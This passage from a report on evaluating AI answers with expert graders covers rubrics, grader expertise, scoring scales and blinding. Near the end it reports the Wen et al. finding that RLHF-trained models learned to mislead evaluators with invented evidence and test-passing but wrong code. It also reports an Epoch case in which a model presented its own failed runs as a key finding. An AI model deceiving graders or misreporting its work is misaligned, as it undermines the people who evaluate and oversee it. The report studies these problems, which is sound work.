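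The abstract draws a broader conclusion, that both systems using the database did better, particularly in giving "comprehensive and well-supported answers". The tests don't support this for the custom system. On completeness, it did not differ significantly from any of the web systems. On evidence, it seems to have done worse than ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini. NotebookLM's lead over the custom system on evidence had a much lower p-value than its lead over any of those three, and the p-values roughly follow the size of the gaps because every system had the same number of grades for a given aspect.

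In their comments, the experts said they were surprised by how competent many answers were. All six systems gave a satisfactory figure for the Lifshitz transition in LSCO. One of the panel's reviews puts it at about 0.18, which would have been wrong under the answer key suggested earlier. The systems did worse on questions that required connecting experiments or noticing that a claim had been overturned.

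An answer from NotebookLM about pairing symmetry had several of these faults. Pairing symmetry describes how the pairing varies with the electrons' direction of travel. In s-wave pairing it has the same sign in every direction, while in d-wave pairing it changes sign and vanishes along the diagonals. NotebookLM correctly reported strong evidence for d-wave pairing. But it also presented s-wave pairing in electron-doped cuprates as still possible, although later papers in the database had revised that view. The answer looked balanced partly because it included this outdated view. It also cited neutron scattering as evidence, which the experts marked as false because the method does not probe pairing symmetry and none of the supplied references mentioned it. Two other references were not about cuprates.

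The web systems cited popular articles and unreviewed preprints, and sometimes repeated a theorist's speculation about an experiment without any caveat. The answers' confident tone made such errors harder for a non-expert to notice.

The systems' use of figures disappointed the experts most. One question was about the size of vortices, the small whirlpools of current that form in these superconductors in a magnetic field. The panel wanted a particular microscope image with a scale bar, which shows that the disturbance around a vortex is about 100 ångströms (10 nanometres) across. Neither system that supplied images found it. Perplexity often returned sketches or artistic renderings. The custom system scored higher for images because it returned real figures, but it selected them mostly by their captions and could not read values from them.

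### How much the significance tests can support

The Mann–Whitney test treats every grade as an independent observation, but these grades came from only nine people. Suppose one physicist likes answers arranged by viewpoint and grades 20 of NotebookLM's answers for balance. That preference could raise all 20 grades, and the test would count them as 20 independent pieces of evidence in NotebookLM's favour, although they reflect one person's taste. Collecting more grades from the same physicist would measure that person's opinion more precisely but reveal little about what other physicists would think.

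A more cautious analysis would calculate each expert's average difference between two systems, then test those nine differences. If all nine experts preferred NotebookLM, a sign test would give a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁹, or about 0.004, which is the smallest value that test can give with nine people. A p-value such as 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ therefore depends much more on the number of grades than on the number of physicists.

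The test also doesn't account for the same expert grading all six answers to a question. Comparing grades within each expert and question would remove differences in strictness and difficulty, which could make a real gap between systems easier to see. The two problems have opposite effects, and we would need the individual grades to tell which matters more.

The preprint reports 37 different comparisons, so at a threshold of 0.05, one or two would be expected to come out significant by chance even if all the systems were equally good. The Bonferroni correction, a strict remedy, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.0014. At that threshold, NotebookLM's lead on balance is significant against all five rivals, and its lead on completeness is significant against all except Gemini. Its lead on evidence is significant only against Claude and the custom system. None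 of the differences between the custom system and the web systems is significant, including the custom system's lead over Perplexity on images (p = 0.00165), which is based on only two graders' scores.

The preprint gives no figure for inter-rater agreement, and neither do the abstract of the PNAS version or Venugopalan and Kim's account of it. This is the study's most serious gap, because without that figure readers can't tell how much NotebookLM's average depends on who graded which questions. If two of the nine experts would often give the same answer a 2 and a 0, the average depends heavily on who graded what, and the grades are much less convincing than if the experts would nearly always agree.

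Researchers can measure agreement only when several people grade the same answers. In *A temporally Anchored Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework for Metabolic and Bariatric Surgery*, a medical study, seven specialists rated every answer to 105 questions from patients. Here, that approach would have required each physicist to grade 402 answers, with four grades for each. It would have been less work to give all nine physicists the same ten questions, or 60 answers, and divide up the rest.

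### Other reasons why NotebookLM may have won

The systems differed in their instructions as well as their sources, but Guo's team concludes that grounding answers in the experimental literature improved them. An earlier version of the paper, *Testing LLM Understanding of Scientific Literature through Expert-Driven Question Answering*, likewise presents the study as a comparison between web search and curated papers.

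The team told NotebookLM to summarise the "major different perspectives or points of view", prefer experimental sources, give numerical results for each perspective and write for someone with a PhD in physics. The rubric rewards balance and evidence, so these instructions effectively told NotebookLM how to score well. The instructions also included a table of materials and some definitions, including one of the Lifshitz transition, which one of the panel's questions was about. The description of the four web systems mentions internet access but no comparable instructions.

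NotebookLM's lead over ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini was clearest for balance, the aspect that its instructions addressed most directly. The custom system's prompt also asked for different points of view, though in less detail, yet its balance score was well below NotebookLM's and not significantly above ChatGPT's or Gemini's. An instruction of that kind was evidently not enough by itself. A detailed instruction combined with better retrieval may have been enough, but the study can't separate their effects.

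Access to papers may also have mattered. According to Venugopalan and Kim, 765 of the experimental papers were open-access, which is fewer than half the number in the database. The web systems may therefore have been unable to read the full text of many papers that NotebookLM was given. In that case, some of the benefit came from access to paywalled papers and did not depend on experts choosing them. A fairer test would give one model the same instructions throughout and change only what it could read: the open web, all the papers in full, or the experts' selection.

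Google also had an interest in the result. Several of the authors worked there, the corresponding author, Eun-Ah Kim of Cornell, was a visiting scientist at Google Research, and a Google product came first. Hiding the systems' names is a safeguard, since a grader who doesn't know which answer is Google's can't deliberately favour it. It is also somewhat reassuring that the authors' own custom system did not win. But hiding names can't correct for choices made before the grading, such as giving NotebookLM the more helpful instructions. Graders could probably also learn to tell the two systems apart, because NotebookLM's answers had numbered perspectives and the custom system's came with figures from papers.

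### A result that could not keep up

Guo's team acknowledges that this kind of evaluation does not scale to other fields or to newer models. It requires a field with a manageable literature and leading specialists who are willing to write questions and grade hundreds of answers. Unlike CMT-Benchmark, it also requires the panel to grade answers again for every new model. The preprint appeared in November 2025 and the journal version in 2026, by which time newer models had replaced the ones tested. The scores therefore don't show what current systems can do.

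The experts also graded only first answers, although several found that the systems improved when asked follow-up questions. In 2025, while the team was writing the paper, some panel members informally tried newer models and thought that these handled text better but still failed to find the right figures. Checking this today would mean collecting new answers to the 67 questions and asking the physicists to grade them. They would also need to regrade some of the 2024 answers alongside the new ones, without being told which were which, because otherwise a higher score might only mean that the graders had become more lenient.

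## Choosing graders with the right expertise

Guo's team recruited leading specialists, but few projects can, so most rely on graders who have less experience or who work on a neighbouring topic. A *deep expert* works on the exact question, while a *near-expert* has trained in the wider field, like a physicist who studies other superconductors.

### What a grader has to know

A grader needs to know the facts, what each method can measure, which ideas the field has abandoned and which views specialists hold now. Noticing the different faults in NotebookLM's answer on pairing symmetry requires different parts of this knowledge. Only deep experts graded the answer, so the last column is an estimate of who else would have noticed each fault.

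| Fault in the answer | Knowledge needed | Who would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Two references are not about cuprates | Which materials are cuprates | A near-expert who opens the references |
| It cites neutron scattering as evidence about pairing symmetry | What the method can measure | A near-expert who has used the method |
| It treats s-wave pairing in electron-doped cuprates as still possible | Which claims later work overturned | A deep expert |

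The s-wave claim is the hardest to catch because researchers made it in early papers, based on how far a magnetic field penetrates the material. A near-expert who looked up those papers would find that they support the answer. Guo and colleagues argue that only people with long experience of a field may know why researchers abandoned ideas that once looked promising.

Knowing a field's current views helps a grader notice what an answer leaves out. Omissions are hard to spot because nothing on the page is wrong. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewing systems. The best system found 71 errors, and the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Human graders may do better, but only if they already know what the answer should include.

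Subject knowledge also doesn't help if graders don't check the answers. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten specialists examined AI answers about research papers, and only one checked the citations without being asked to.

### Three groups of graders in CLINB

Huebscher, Mach and colleagues (2025), in *CLINB*, compared graders with different levels of expertise. CLINB is a test of climate knowledge that Google DeepMind built with outside climate scientists. Three groups worked on it:

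- Six senior academics, the "Scientists". Five are climate scientists who have had leading roles in major assessments such as those of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, and the sixth specialises in climate finance.
- Forty "Experts", mostly PhD students and postdoctoral researchers.
- Seventeen "Advocates", who run public workshops based on IPCC reports. They were hardly laypeople, since nine had PhDs and ten had written or co-written a scientific paper.

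The questions came from the logs of a public chatbot about climate change. The scientists chose about 30 for each of six topics. They labelled 35.7% of the questions high-confidence (authoritative sources answer them), 35.1% advanced (they require technical sophistication), and 29.2% open (researchers actively debate them).

The team then turned preferences between answers into rubrics. Experts and Advocates first wrote at least three answers to each question with help from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the model added two of its own. The Experts and Advocates then compared pairs of answers, excluding their own, and marked the aspects on which each was better. This produced 8,654 preferences, or about two for each pair. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the answers and preferences to draft a rubric for each question, with score bands and a "cheat sheet" of essential points and common mistakes. The Scientists edited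 the drafts, mostly lightly.

Counting votes would have been simpler but risky. For example, one question was about how the CESM1 Large Ensemble, a large set of runs of one climate model, works and which component models it contains. The answer with the most votes named the wrong version of the atmosphere model, CAM4 instead of CAM5, which a climate researcher who has never used CESM1 could easily miss. At least one rater had commented on the confusion. A comment from one well-informed grader was more useful here than several votes for the clearest answer, since the rubric made technical accuracy a separate criterion.

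### The Experts and the automated grader disagree

Huebscher's team used the rubrics to test six 2025 models without web search, along with the best of the human-and-AI answers, which they call hybrids. The LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received the rubric and a report on which cited links worked. It compared each pair of answers six times, reversing their order in three. The Experts then compared answers from the top five systems in 1,976 contests, with three Experts judging each.

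The team converted the results into Elo scores. On the usual scale, the probability that system A beats system B is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), where R_A and R_B are their scores. A system with a 100-point lead therefore wins about 64% of the time. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals.

| System | Automated grader | Experts | Scientists (disputed contests only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1150 ± 19 | 906 ± 18 | 1040 ± 115 |
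| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1135 ± 19 | 1115 ± 20 | 1149 ± 111 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1018 ± 18 | 950 ± 20 | 959 ± 114 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 969 ± 18 | 1015 ± 18 | 943 ± 144 |
| Hybrid | 945 ± 18 | 1015 ± 20 | 910 ± 115 |

Scores are comparable only within a column, because each column has its own average. The automated grader ranked GPT-5 first, narrowly ahead of Claude, while the Experts ranked GPT-5 last. The intervals are far too narrow for chance to explain this disagreement.

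The Scientists regraded 72 of the contests on which the Experts and the automated grader had disagreed. Huebscher and colleagues conclude that the Scientists sided with the automated grader. The Scientists' ranking matches the automated grader's, except that they put Claude ahead of GPT-5, as the Experts had.

But 72 contests is a small sample. If spread evenly, it gives about seven contests for each of the ten pairings of five systems. Claude and the hybrid are the only two systems whose intervals don't overlap. GPT-5 leads the hybrid, the lowest-ranked system, by 130 points, but that lead has an uncertainty of roughly 160, so even the order of those two is uncertain.

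The choice of contests also affects what the scores mean. In a disputed contest that involved GPT-5, the automated grader had probably preferred GPT-5's answer and the Experts had preferred the other one. If the Scientists had agreed with the automated grader nearly every time, GPT-5 would have finished far ahead. Its score of 1040 suggests that they agreed with the automated grader somewhat more often than with the Experts.

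The Scientists were not independent of the automated grader either. They had edited its rubrics and co-authored the paper that presents it as validated. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that did the grading, had also drafted those rubrics, so the Scientists had read its description of a good answer before they reviewed its judgments.

Some of the team's other tests ease this concern. Without the question-specific rubrics, the automated grader still ranked GPT-5 first, at 1185 ± 20. With Gemini's draft rubrics, before the Scientists edited them, GPT-5 and Claude tied for first. So GPT-5's high rank doesn't depend on what the Scientists wrote. But these tests only measure how the rubrics affected the automated grader. Editing the rubrics may also have changed what the Scientists themselves looked for. To rule that out, senior climate scientists who have never seen the rubrics would need to regrade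 the disputed contests.

CLINB can't show whether the groups disagreed most on the open questions, which would have been the most useful result for choosing graders. Huebscher's team broke down the final scores by question type only for the automated grader, whose rankings were similar for all three types, although hybrids did slightly better on the high-confidence questions. If the 72 regraded contests had the same mix of question types as the full set, only about 21 involved open questions.

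### Were the Experts used to Gemini's style?

Huebscher and colleagues suspect familiarity bias, a preference for what one is used to. The Experts had read answers written by Gemini or with its help in the earlier phases, whereas GPT-5 writes more tersely and uses more mathematical notation. Some Experts may also have already seen the competing hybrid answers, which came from those phases.

Familiarity does not seem to be the main cause. The Experts placed the Gemini-based answers, from Gemini 2.5 Pro and the hybrid, above those from both OpenAI models, but they placed Claude 100 points above either, even though it had played no part in the earlier phases. Their scores for separate aspects suggest another cause.

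| System | Knowledge | Presentation | Citations | Images | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 975 | 902 | 970 | 633 | 906 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1067 | 1098 | 1244 | 862 | 1115 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1078 | 935 | 808 | 716 | 950 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 970 | 1062 | 1043 | 1042 | 1015 |
| Hybrid | 831 | 922 | 842 | 1486 | 1015 |

The Experts rated GPT-5 about as high as Gemini on knowledge and much higher than the hybrid. GPT-5 did much worse on images because it supplied none, although the instructions made them optional. The hybrid ranked last on knowledge but tied for second overall, and its images were rated by far the best. The Scientists cared less about images, so much of the conflict between the two groups may come from how much weight each gave to images, which has little to do with expertise or familiarity.

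Familiarity could explain GPT-5's low score for presentation, but so could a reasonable dislike of dense notation. Two experiments could separate these explanations. Experts who had never seen Gemini's answers could grade the same contests, and the original Experts could grade them again after an editor had put every answer into the same style. Without such a test, familiarity is a plausible guess about the cause of part of the gap.

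Style still influences senior graders. On a question about the best data and tools for modelling climate risk, the Scientists preferred a model's answer for its style and clarity. The automated grader rated the hybrid higher because the rubric required a discussion of uncertainty, and the model's answer had little. The model's answer also had invalid links for two of its seven references, and its image was missing.

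### Matching the panel to the question

The right grader depends on what the grade is for. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) found that an LLM judge agreed more closely with near-experts than with deep experts. It recommends deep experts for judging detailed content and near-experts for predicting what a general user would think. It also suggests having experts write their own questions, which makes it likely that they know the topic well. A project with few deep experts could give them the questions about disputed or revised claims and leave questions about settled claims to near-experts.

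The score on a contested question can depend on the mix of graders. Suppose nine physicists grade an answer that argues for a quantum critical point. If six accept the argument and give it 2, and three reject it and give it 0, the average is 1.33. If only three accept it, the average falls to 0.67. Adding more graders in the same proportions would make the average more precise but would not change it.

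Researchers should therefore ask graders for their views before showing them any answers, have someone from each main camp grade every answer, and report each camp's average separately. The members of Guo's panel had differing perspectives and wrote questions to cover them, but the paper describes no step to ensure that graders with rival views scored each answer. Someone still has to decide which views to include and in what proportion, since a position that almost no specialist holds doesn't need half the panel.

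Several graders are useful even when they share a school of thought. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts and language models named the limitations of studies on microbes and cancer. The experts generally named different, complementary limitations, while the models tended to repeat the same ones.

Researchers should also record anything that gives a grader a stake in the result, such as working for a company whose system is in the test, having written one of the disputed papers, or having helped to build the rubric or the automated grader. Recording employment alone is not enough, as CLINB shows. Google's commercial interest is unlikely to explain a result that put its best model fourth, but the Scientists' part in making the rubrics bears directly on their verdict. Researchers should record graders' earlier exposure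 to each system too, because nobody can test for familiarity bias afterwards without it.

### Do credentials predict good grading?

Studies of related tasks suggest that credentials, though easy to check, predict little about performance among people who are already qualified. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) reports on six workshops in which 123 specialists in health, ecology and biosecurity rated each other's expertise, then estimated quantities whose true values the researchers knew. The ratings generally rose with experience but were a poor guide to accuracy. The correlation between rating and error ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it, where a negative value means that higher-rated people were more accurate.

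None of these correlations was statistically significant, but each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, so a modest effect would have been hard to detect. Their average, weighted by workshop size, is about −0.18, which would mean reputation explains about 3% of the variation in accuracy. After discussion, the group's average estimate was about as accurate as the best-regarded member's first estimate, or more accurate. This favours using a panel over a single highly regarded grader, at least where a true answer exists.

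Reviewing a paper is somewhat like grading an AI's answer. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers for a medical journal with editors' ratings of their 2,856 reviews. Academic rank and training in critical appraisal did not predict better reviews. A model that combined all the background variables had an area under the curve of 0.52 to 0.53. This is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen good review above a randomly chosen worse one, so guessing would score 0.5.

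The journal had already stopped using reviewers who regularly did poor work, which makes any effect of credentials harder to see. The study therefore isn't evidence that a journal or an AI lab could recruit people at random. Credentials are useful for identifying qualified candidates, and Callaham and Tercier recommend then rating the candidates' actual reviews.

In CLINB, the Experts rated answers curated by Advocates slightly higher than those curated by other Experts, at 1048 ± 24 against 1013 ± 13. The Advocates' own scores for the four kinds of answer spanned 82 points, more than the Experts' 51. Huebscher and colleagues nevertheless describe the Advocates' scores as close together, and think this shows that the Advocates were worse at telling good answers from bad. The two groups disagreed about the answers that a model had made by merging all the others. The Advocates scored these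 78 points higher than the answers curated by Experts, while the Experts scored them 16 points lower. Perhaps the merged answers looked more complete than they were, but the scores alone can't show which group was right.

### Testing graders on planted errors

A more direct way to choose graders is to insert known errors into some answers and see who finds them. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a similar experiment in which reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal, read papers containing nine deliberate major errors. They found about 2.6 to 3 on average. For one paper the standard deviation was 1.9, so some reviewers found several more errors than others. A test has to show such differences to help with selection.

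To test the cuprate panel, researchers could take a sound answer, add the false claim about neutron scattering, present the outdated view of s-wave pairing as current, and delete the rival explanation of the specific-heat peak. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* advises giving such a test to novices as well. If the novices do as well as the specialists, either the test doesn't measure expertise or the specialists don't have it. The test also shouldn't be so easy that everyone passes or so hard that everyone fails.

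A planted error must be an actual error. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) warns that an inserted change may turn out to be an acceptable variation, and that a reviewer may find a real mistake that nobody planted. An answer key would count that finding as a false alarm, so a specialist should read the unexpected objections. On a contested question, a claim from the opposing side can't serve as a planted error, but it can serve as a control, since a grader who marks a defensible minority view as false may be grading the conclusion instead of the argument.

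Another reason to include sound passages is that a grader could otherwise find every error by objecting to everything. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of how experts rate teaching videos with AI help, mixed 26 deliberately wrong AI scores with 80 correct ones. The researchers kept only errors that a rater could verify from the video. They warned raters that the AI could be wrong but did not say that any errors were planted.

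A language model can draft the errors, so specialists need not spend much time writing them. In *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), two evaluators compared factual errors written by a language model with errors written by an expert, without knowing which were which. They rated about 85% of the pairs as ties. A specialist would still have to confirm that each statement is false and that spotting the error requires the right knowledge.

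The case for testing graders with planted errors rests more on reasoning than on direct evidence. Researchers don't seem to have tested whether credentials or scores on these tests better predict how well someone grades AI answers. The tests also cover only the faults their makers thought of, and a grader who spots a false claim about neutron scattering may still be poor at weighing two rival explanations.

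Choosing the right graders matters partly because training is unreliable. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training did not improve their reviews, though the trials varied widely and the estimate was imprecise. A structured tool can help with narrower tasks. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, trained junior researchers who used an online tool based on a reporting checklist detected inadequate reporting of clinical trials more accurately than the journals' usual process.

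## Setting the criteria and collecting the grades

Even well-chosen graders can produce misleading grades if the criteria are vague, the scale hides differences or the answers reveal which system wrote them. Researchers can detect most of these mistakes, but only if they have collected the right data, so they need to plan the checks before grading starts.

### Turning "good reasoning" into items

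If researchers ask physicists only to grade "good reasoning", one may reward thoroughness and another caution. A rubric gives both the same criteria. *FrontierScience* (2026), a benchmark that includes open-ended research problems, uses pass/fail items such as whether the response includes a particular equation. Some items cover intermediate steps, so the score doesn't depend only on the final answer.

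This sample rubric is for the question "Does the specific-heat peak in cuprates point to a quantum critical point?"

| Aspect | How to award the points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Use of evidence | 1 for saying that specific heat divided by temperature peaks near the doping where the pseudogap ends; 1 for saying that it keeps rising there as the sample cools | 2 |
| Rival explanations | 1 for naming the Lifshitz transition as another possible cause; 1 for answering the main objection to the answer's own conclusion | 2 |
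| Uncertainty | 1 for saying that specialists disagree; 1 for naming a result that would change the conclusion | 2 |
| Strength of argument | 2 if the evidence supports the conclusion as worded; 1 if the wording is too strong; 0 if the conclusion doesn't follow | 2 |
| Factual accuracy | 2 for no errors; 1 for errors that don't affect the conclusion; 0 for an error that the conclusion depends on | 2 |

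The rubric gives no points for reaching a particular conclusion, so physicists from either camp can give full marks to an answer they disagree with. But the conclusion determines which objection an answer must address. An answer that accepts the critical point must deal with the Lifshitz explanation, while one that rejects it must account for the continued rise on cooling. *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026), which evaluates AI agents on physics research, also has criteria that apply only to certain methods, evidence or conclusions.

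Graders can award most of the points for evidence, rival explanations and uncertainty by checking whether a statement is there. The strength of an argument takes more judgement to grade, and graders tend to agree less on such criteria. In *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (2026), three experts independently annotated 24 papers. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.92 on which research design a paper used, but 0.75 on how credibly it applied the design. In *Exposía* (2026), two instructors graded each student research proposal on 36 criteria and agreed least about the content (motivation, approach and methodology). LLM judges have similar trouble with criteria such as "no overlooked flaws", according to *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025).

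Low agreement is not a good reason to drop the item on argument, since judging arguments is why the project needs experts.

The item on factual accuracy may catch deceptive answers as well as plain mistakes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested whether people and language models trying to persuade others of true or false answers would avoid false statements and rely on ones that were technically true but misleading. Only 51 of 3,563 conversations (1.4%) contained misleading statements without any false ones. Judges also agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category. If scientific answers are similar, a grader who checks the facts carefully will find at least one false statement in most deceptive answers. That similarity is far from certain, because the persuaders were arguing for a side and a chatbot's answer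 may mislead by leaving something out.

A pilot with ten or so answers will show which items need work. In *Exposía*, several criteria received the same grade more than 90% of the time. An item like that does little to distinguish systems, though it may be worth keeping if failing it would be serious. If two items almost always get the same grade as each other, they may measure the same thing, or graders may be forming an overall impression and marking every item to match. If experts keep mentioning a fault in their comments that doesn't lower the grade, the rubric is missing an item for it.

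### What each scale loses

| Scale | What it loses |
|---|---|
| One grade from 0 to 2 | Differences between answers that get the same grade |
| One grade from 1 to 9 | A shared meaning, since one grader's 6 may be another's 8 |
| Itemised points | Qualities that no item covers, and how the parts fit together |
| Pairwise choice | How much better the winner is, and whether either answer is any good |

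A 0 to 2 scale is quick to use, and graders can learn what each grade means. The superconductivity panel used it to grade each of four aspects. When most answers are good, however, they all get a 2, and the grades no longer distinguish the best systems.

A 1 to 9 scale allows finer distinctions but gives extra influence to graders who use all of it. Suppose Grader P gives answer A a 6 and answer B a 5, while Grader Q gives A a 3 and B an 8. They disagree about which is better, but B averages 6.5 and A only 4.5 because Q's scores are further apart. Researchers can spot this problem by comparing each grader's average and spread. They can reduce it by describing each level of the scale in words and having every grader score all the systems on a given question.

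Itemised points show why an answer lost marks, but somebody has to decide how much each item is worth. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers grading each other's paper reviews at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, differed in how they combined their grades for separate criteria into an overall score. A fixed formula removes that variation, but its weights may not be the best ones. Asking experts for a separate overall grade from 0 to 2 helps check the rubric. If they often give a 0 to answers with high point totals, the rubric has missed something or weighted it badly.

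Pairwise choices avoid differences in strictness between graders, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of systems. Six systems make 15 pairs for each question, so 60 questions make 900 pairs, or 2,700 comparisons with three graders each. Ranking all six answers at once gives the same 15 preferences with much less reading. It also helps to check pairwise choices for circles, where a grader prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A few are normal when answers are close, but if there are many, the grader may be guessing or judging a different quality each time.

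For a contested question, itemised points with a separate overall grade are probably the best choice. They let researchers examine an answer's argument separately from its account of the debate, which a single grade or a pairwise choice does not allow. Pairwise grading makes more sense when researchers only need to choose between systems.

### How good is good enough?

An average score does not show whether anyone could rely on the answers, so researchers also need a pass standard. *FrontierScience* counts 7 points out of 10 as a success. On the sample rubric, an answer whose conclusion rests on an invented measurement could still pass by earning all six points for evidence, rival explanations and uncertainty, and one for its argument, despite getting none for accuracy.

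*From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* avoids this problem by making the two judgements separately. Its rubrics have twenty half-point items, but whether an agent has resolved the research question depends on whether it has met the essential requirements, not on its total. For the cuprate question, a rule might be that an answer fails if it gets 0 for either accuracy or argument, whatever its total.

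Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores. When analysing a data centre, two Claude models did reach the level Epoch would expect of a contractor. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to let them grade.

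Those results came out in November 2026. Epoch had published an earlier round in October, with 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that each model had roughly the information a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account, and made one attempt without human help. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met an average of 65% of the rubric items.

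In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) count a score of 65% as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised such work from an employee. In one example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. An experiment with that mistake could meet most of a rubric's criteria and still be useless.

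The employee standard suits Epoch's purpose of finding out whether it could hand over its own work. Another employer might accept work that Epoch would send back, or send back work that Epoch would accept. Other tests define a pass differently. In a study of freelance projects by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a panel of 40 judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the work. Jones (2025) reports in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects, but that result is from October 2025 and is weak evidence about current systems.

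Requiring work to meet every criterion is the strictest standard, and each added criterion makes it harder to pass. None of Lee and colleagues' AI-written papers did. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports a similar result for AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects. Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the criteria overall, but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks.

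Researchers can test a pass standard by mixing specialists' answers in with the AI answers. If the specialists' answers also fail, the standard is too high or the rubric includes requirements that specialists don't consider necessary. Researchers should also ask each grader whether they would accept the answer from a colleague, then compare the replies with the pass and fail grades. A standard is fragile if lowering the threshold from 7 points to 6 changes which system does best.

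### Hiding the system and evening out the style

Graders shouldn't know which system wrote an answer, but removing the system's name is often not enough, because length, headings, citation style and figures can reveal it. Researchers can give every answer the same font, heading levels and reference format, and set a word limit in the prompt. They should not rewrite the prose, because an editor who clarifies a confusing sentence may also repair the reasoning. To check whether graders could still identify the systems, researchers can ask them afterwards to guess which one wrote each answer and compare their accuracy with chance, which is about 17% for six systems.

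Goldberg's team has strong evidence that expert graders favor longer reviews. The team took ten reviews of NeurIPS papers and padded them from an average of 268 words to 755 by repeating summaries, copying the paper's abstract and writing out the multiple-choice answers. It then randomly assigned 458 people who had reviewed or overseen reviews at the conference to grade either an original or a padded version. The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a 7-point scale. If you drew one grade at random for each version of a review, the padded version's grade would be higher 64% of the time, counting a tie as half.

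The padding raised the grade for coverage by 0.83 points on a 5-point scale, even though it covered nothing new. Grades for how well the reviewer understood the paper rose by 0.25 points. The people who oversee reviewers were less affected than ordinary reviewers (0.39 points against 0.58), but there were only 124 of them and the difference could be due to chance. Asking for separate grades doesn't stop length from raising them, and experience may not either.

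Longer answers may be better, so a correlation between length and grades would not prove that a panel has this bias. The panel could test for it by repeating the NeurIPS experiment on a small scale, padding a few answers and randomly choosing which graders see which version.

Labelling a text as AI-written can also change its grade, though the results are mixed and come from general readers. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated the quality of advice that was randomly labelled as AI or human. The average rating was 3.60 with an AI label and 3.91 with a human one. Whatever the label, advice actually written by a language model scored higher than advice written by people, 4.05 to 3.46. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) likewise found that readers slightly preferred AI-written text when it had no label, but favoured whichever text was labelled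 as human, even when the label was wrong. But *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect of labels on ratings of short stories, which averaged 4.37 without a label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.72 with a human one.

An AI label that applies to every answer can't favour one system over another, although it might make graders harsher overall. The label matters most when the test includes answers by people, as it should when checking the pass standard. To measure the label's effect, a panel could use the design of *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024), which told only some readers how the writers had used AI.

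Blinding cannot hide what an answer argues. After adjusting for review length and other people's grades, Goldberg's team found that NeurIPS authors graded reviews 1.4 points lower when the reviews recommended rejecting their paper than when they recommended accepting it. A physicist might similarly give a lower grade to an answer that dismisses a favourite theory. If graders state their views beforehand, researchers can check whether each one gives higher grades to answers that agree with those views.

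### Persuasive wrong answers

Blind grading does not stop people from approving well-presented errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared two small language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. One model answered questions about a long passage, and the other wrote computer programs. The evaluators didn't know which version they were grading, had done warm-up examples, and earned more for correct verdicts.

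The training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes more convincing. For questions about a passage, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For programs, the share rose by 18.3 percentage points. After training with the first reward model, evaluators judged 58.5% of answers incorrectly, which is worse than chance.

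Evaluators said that the trained model selected or invented supporting evidence, built consistent but untrue arguments, and made subtle errors about cause and effect. The programming model learned to write code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try. Evaluators also became more confident in their wrong verdicts, so a grader's confidence is a poor way to find grading errors.

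These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the graders were 35 freelancers, who had three minutes per answer, and ten engineering and computer-science students, who had ten minutes per program, rather than scientists. A physicist with more time would surely catch more errors, but today's models also write far better. Graders should have enough time to open the references, and the project should require them to do so for at least the claims that the conclusion depends on. The project can also plant errors in the real test, as it may already have done when choosing its graders. If graders approve many of these errors, the project should review their other grades.

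### Order, practice and discussion

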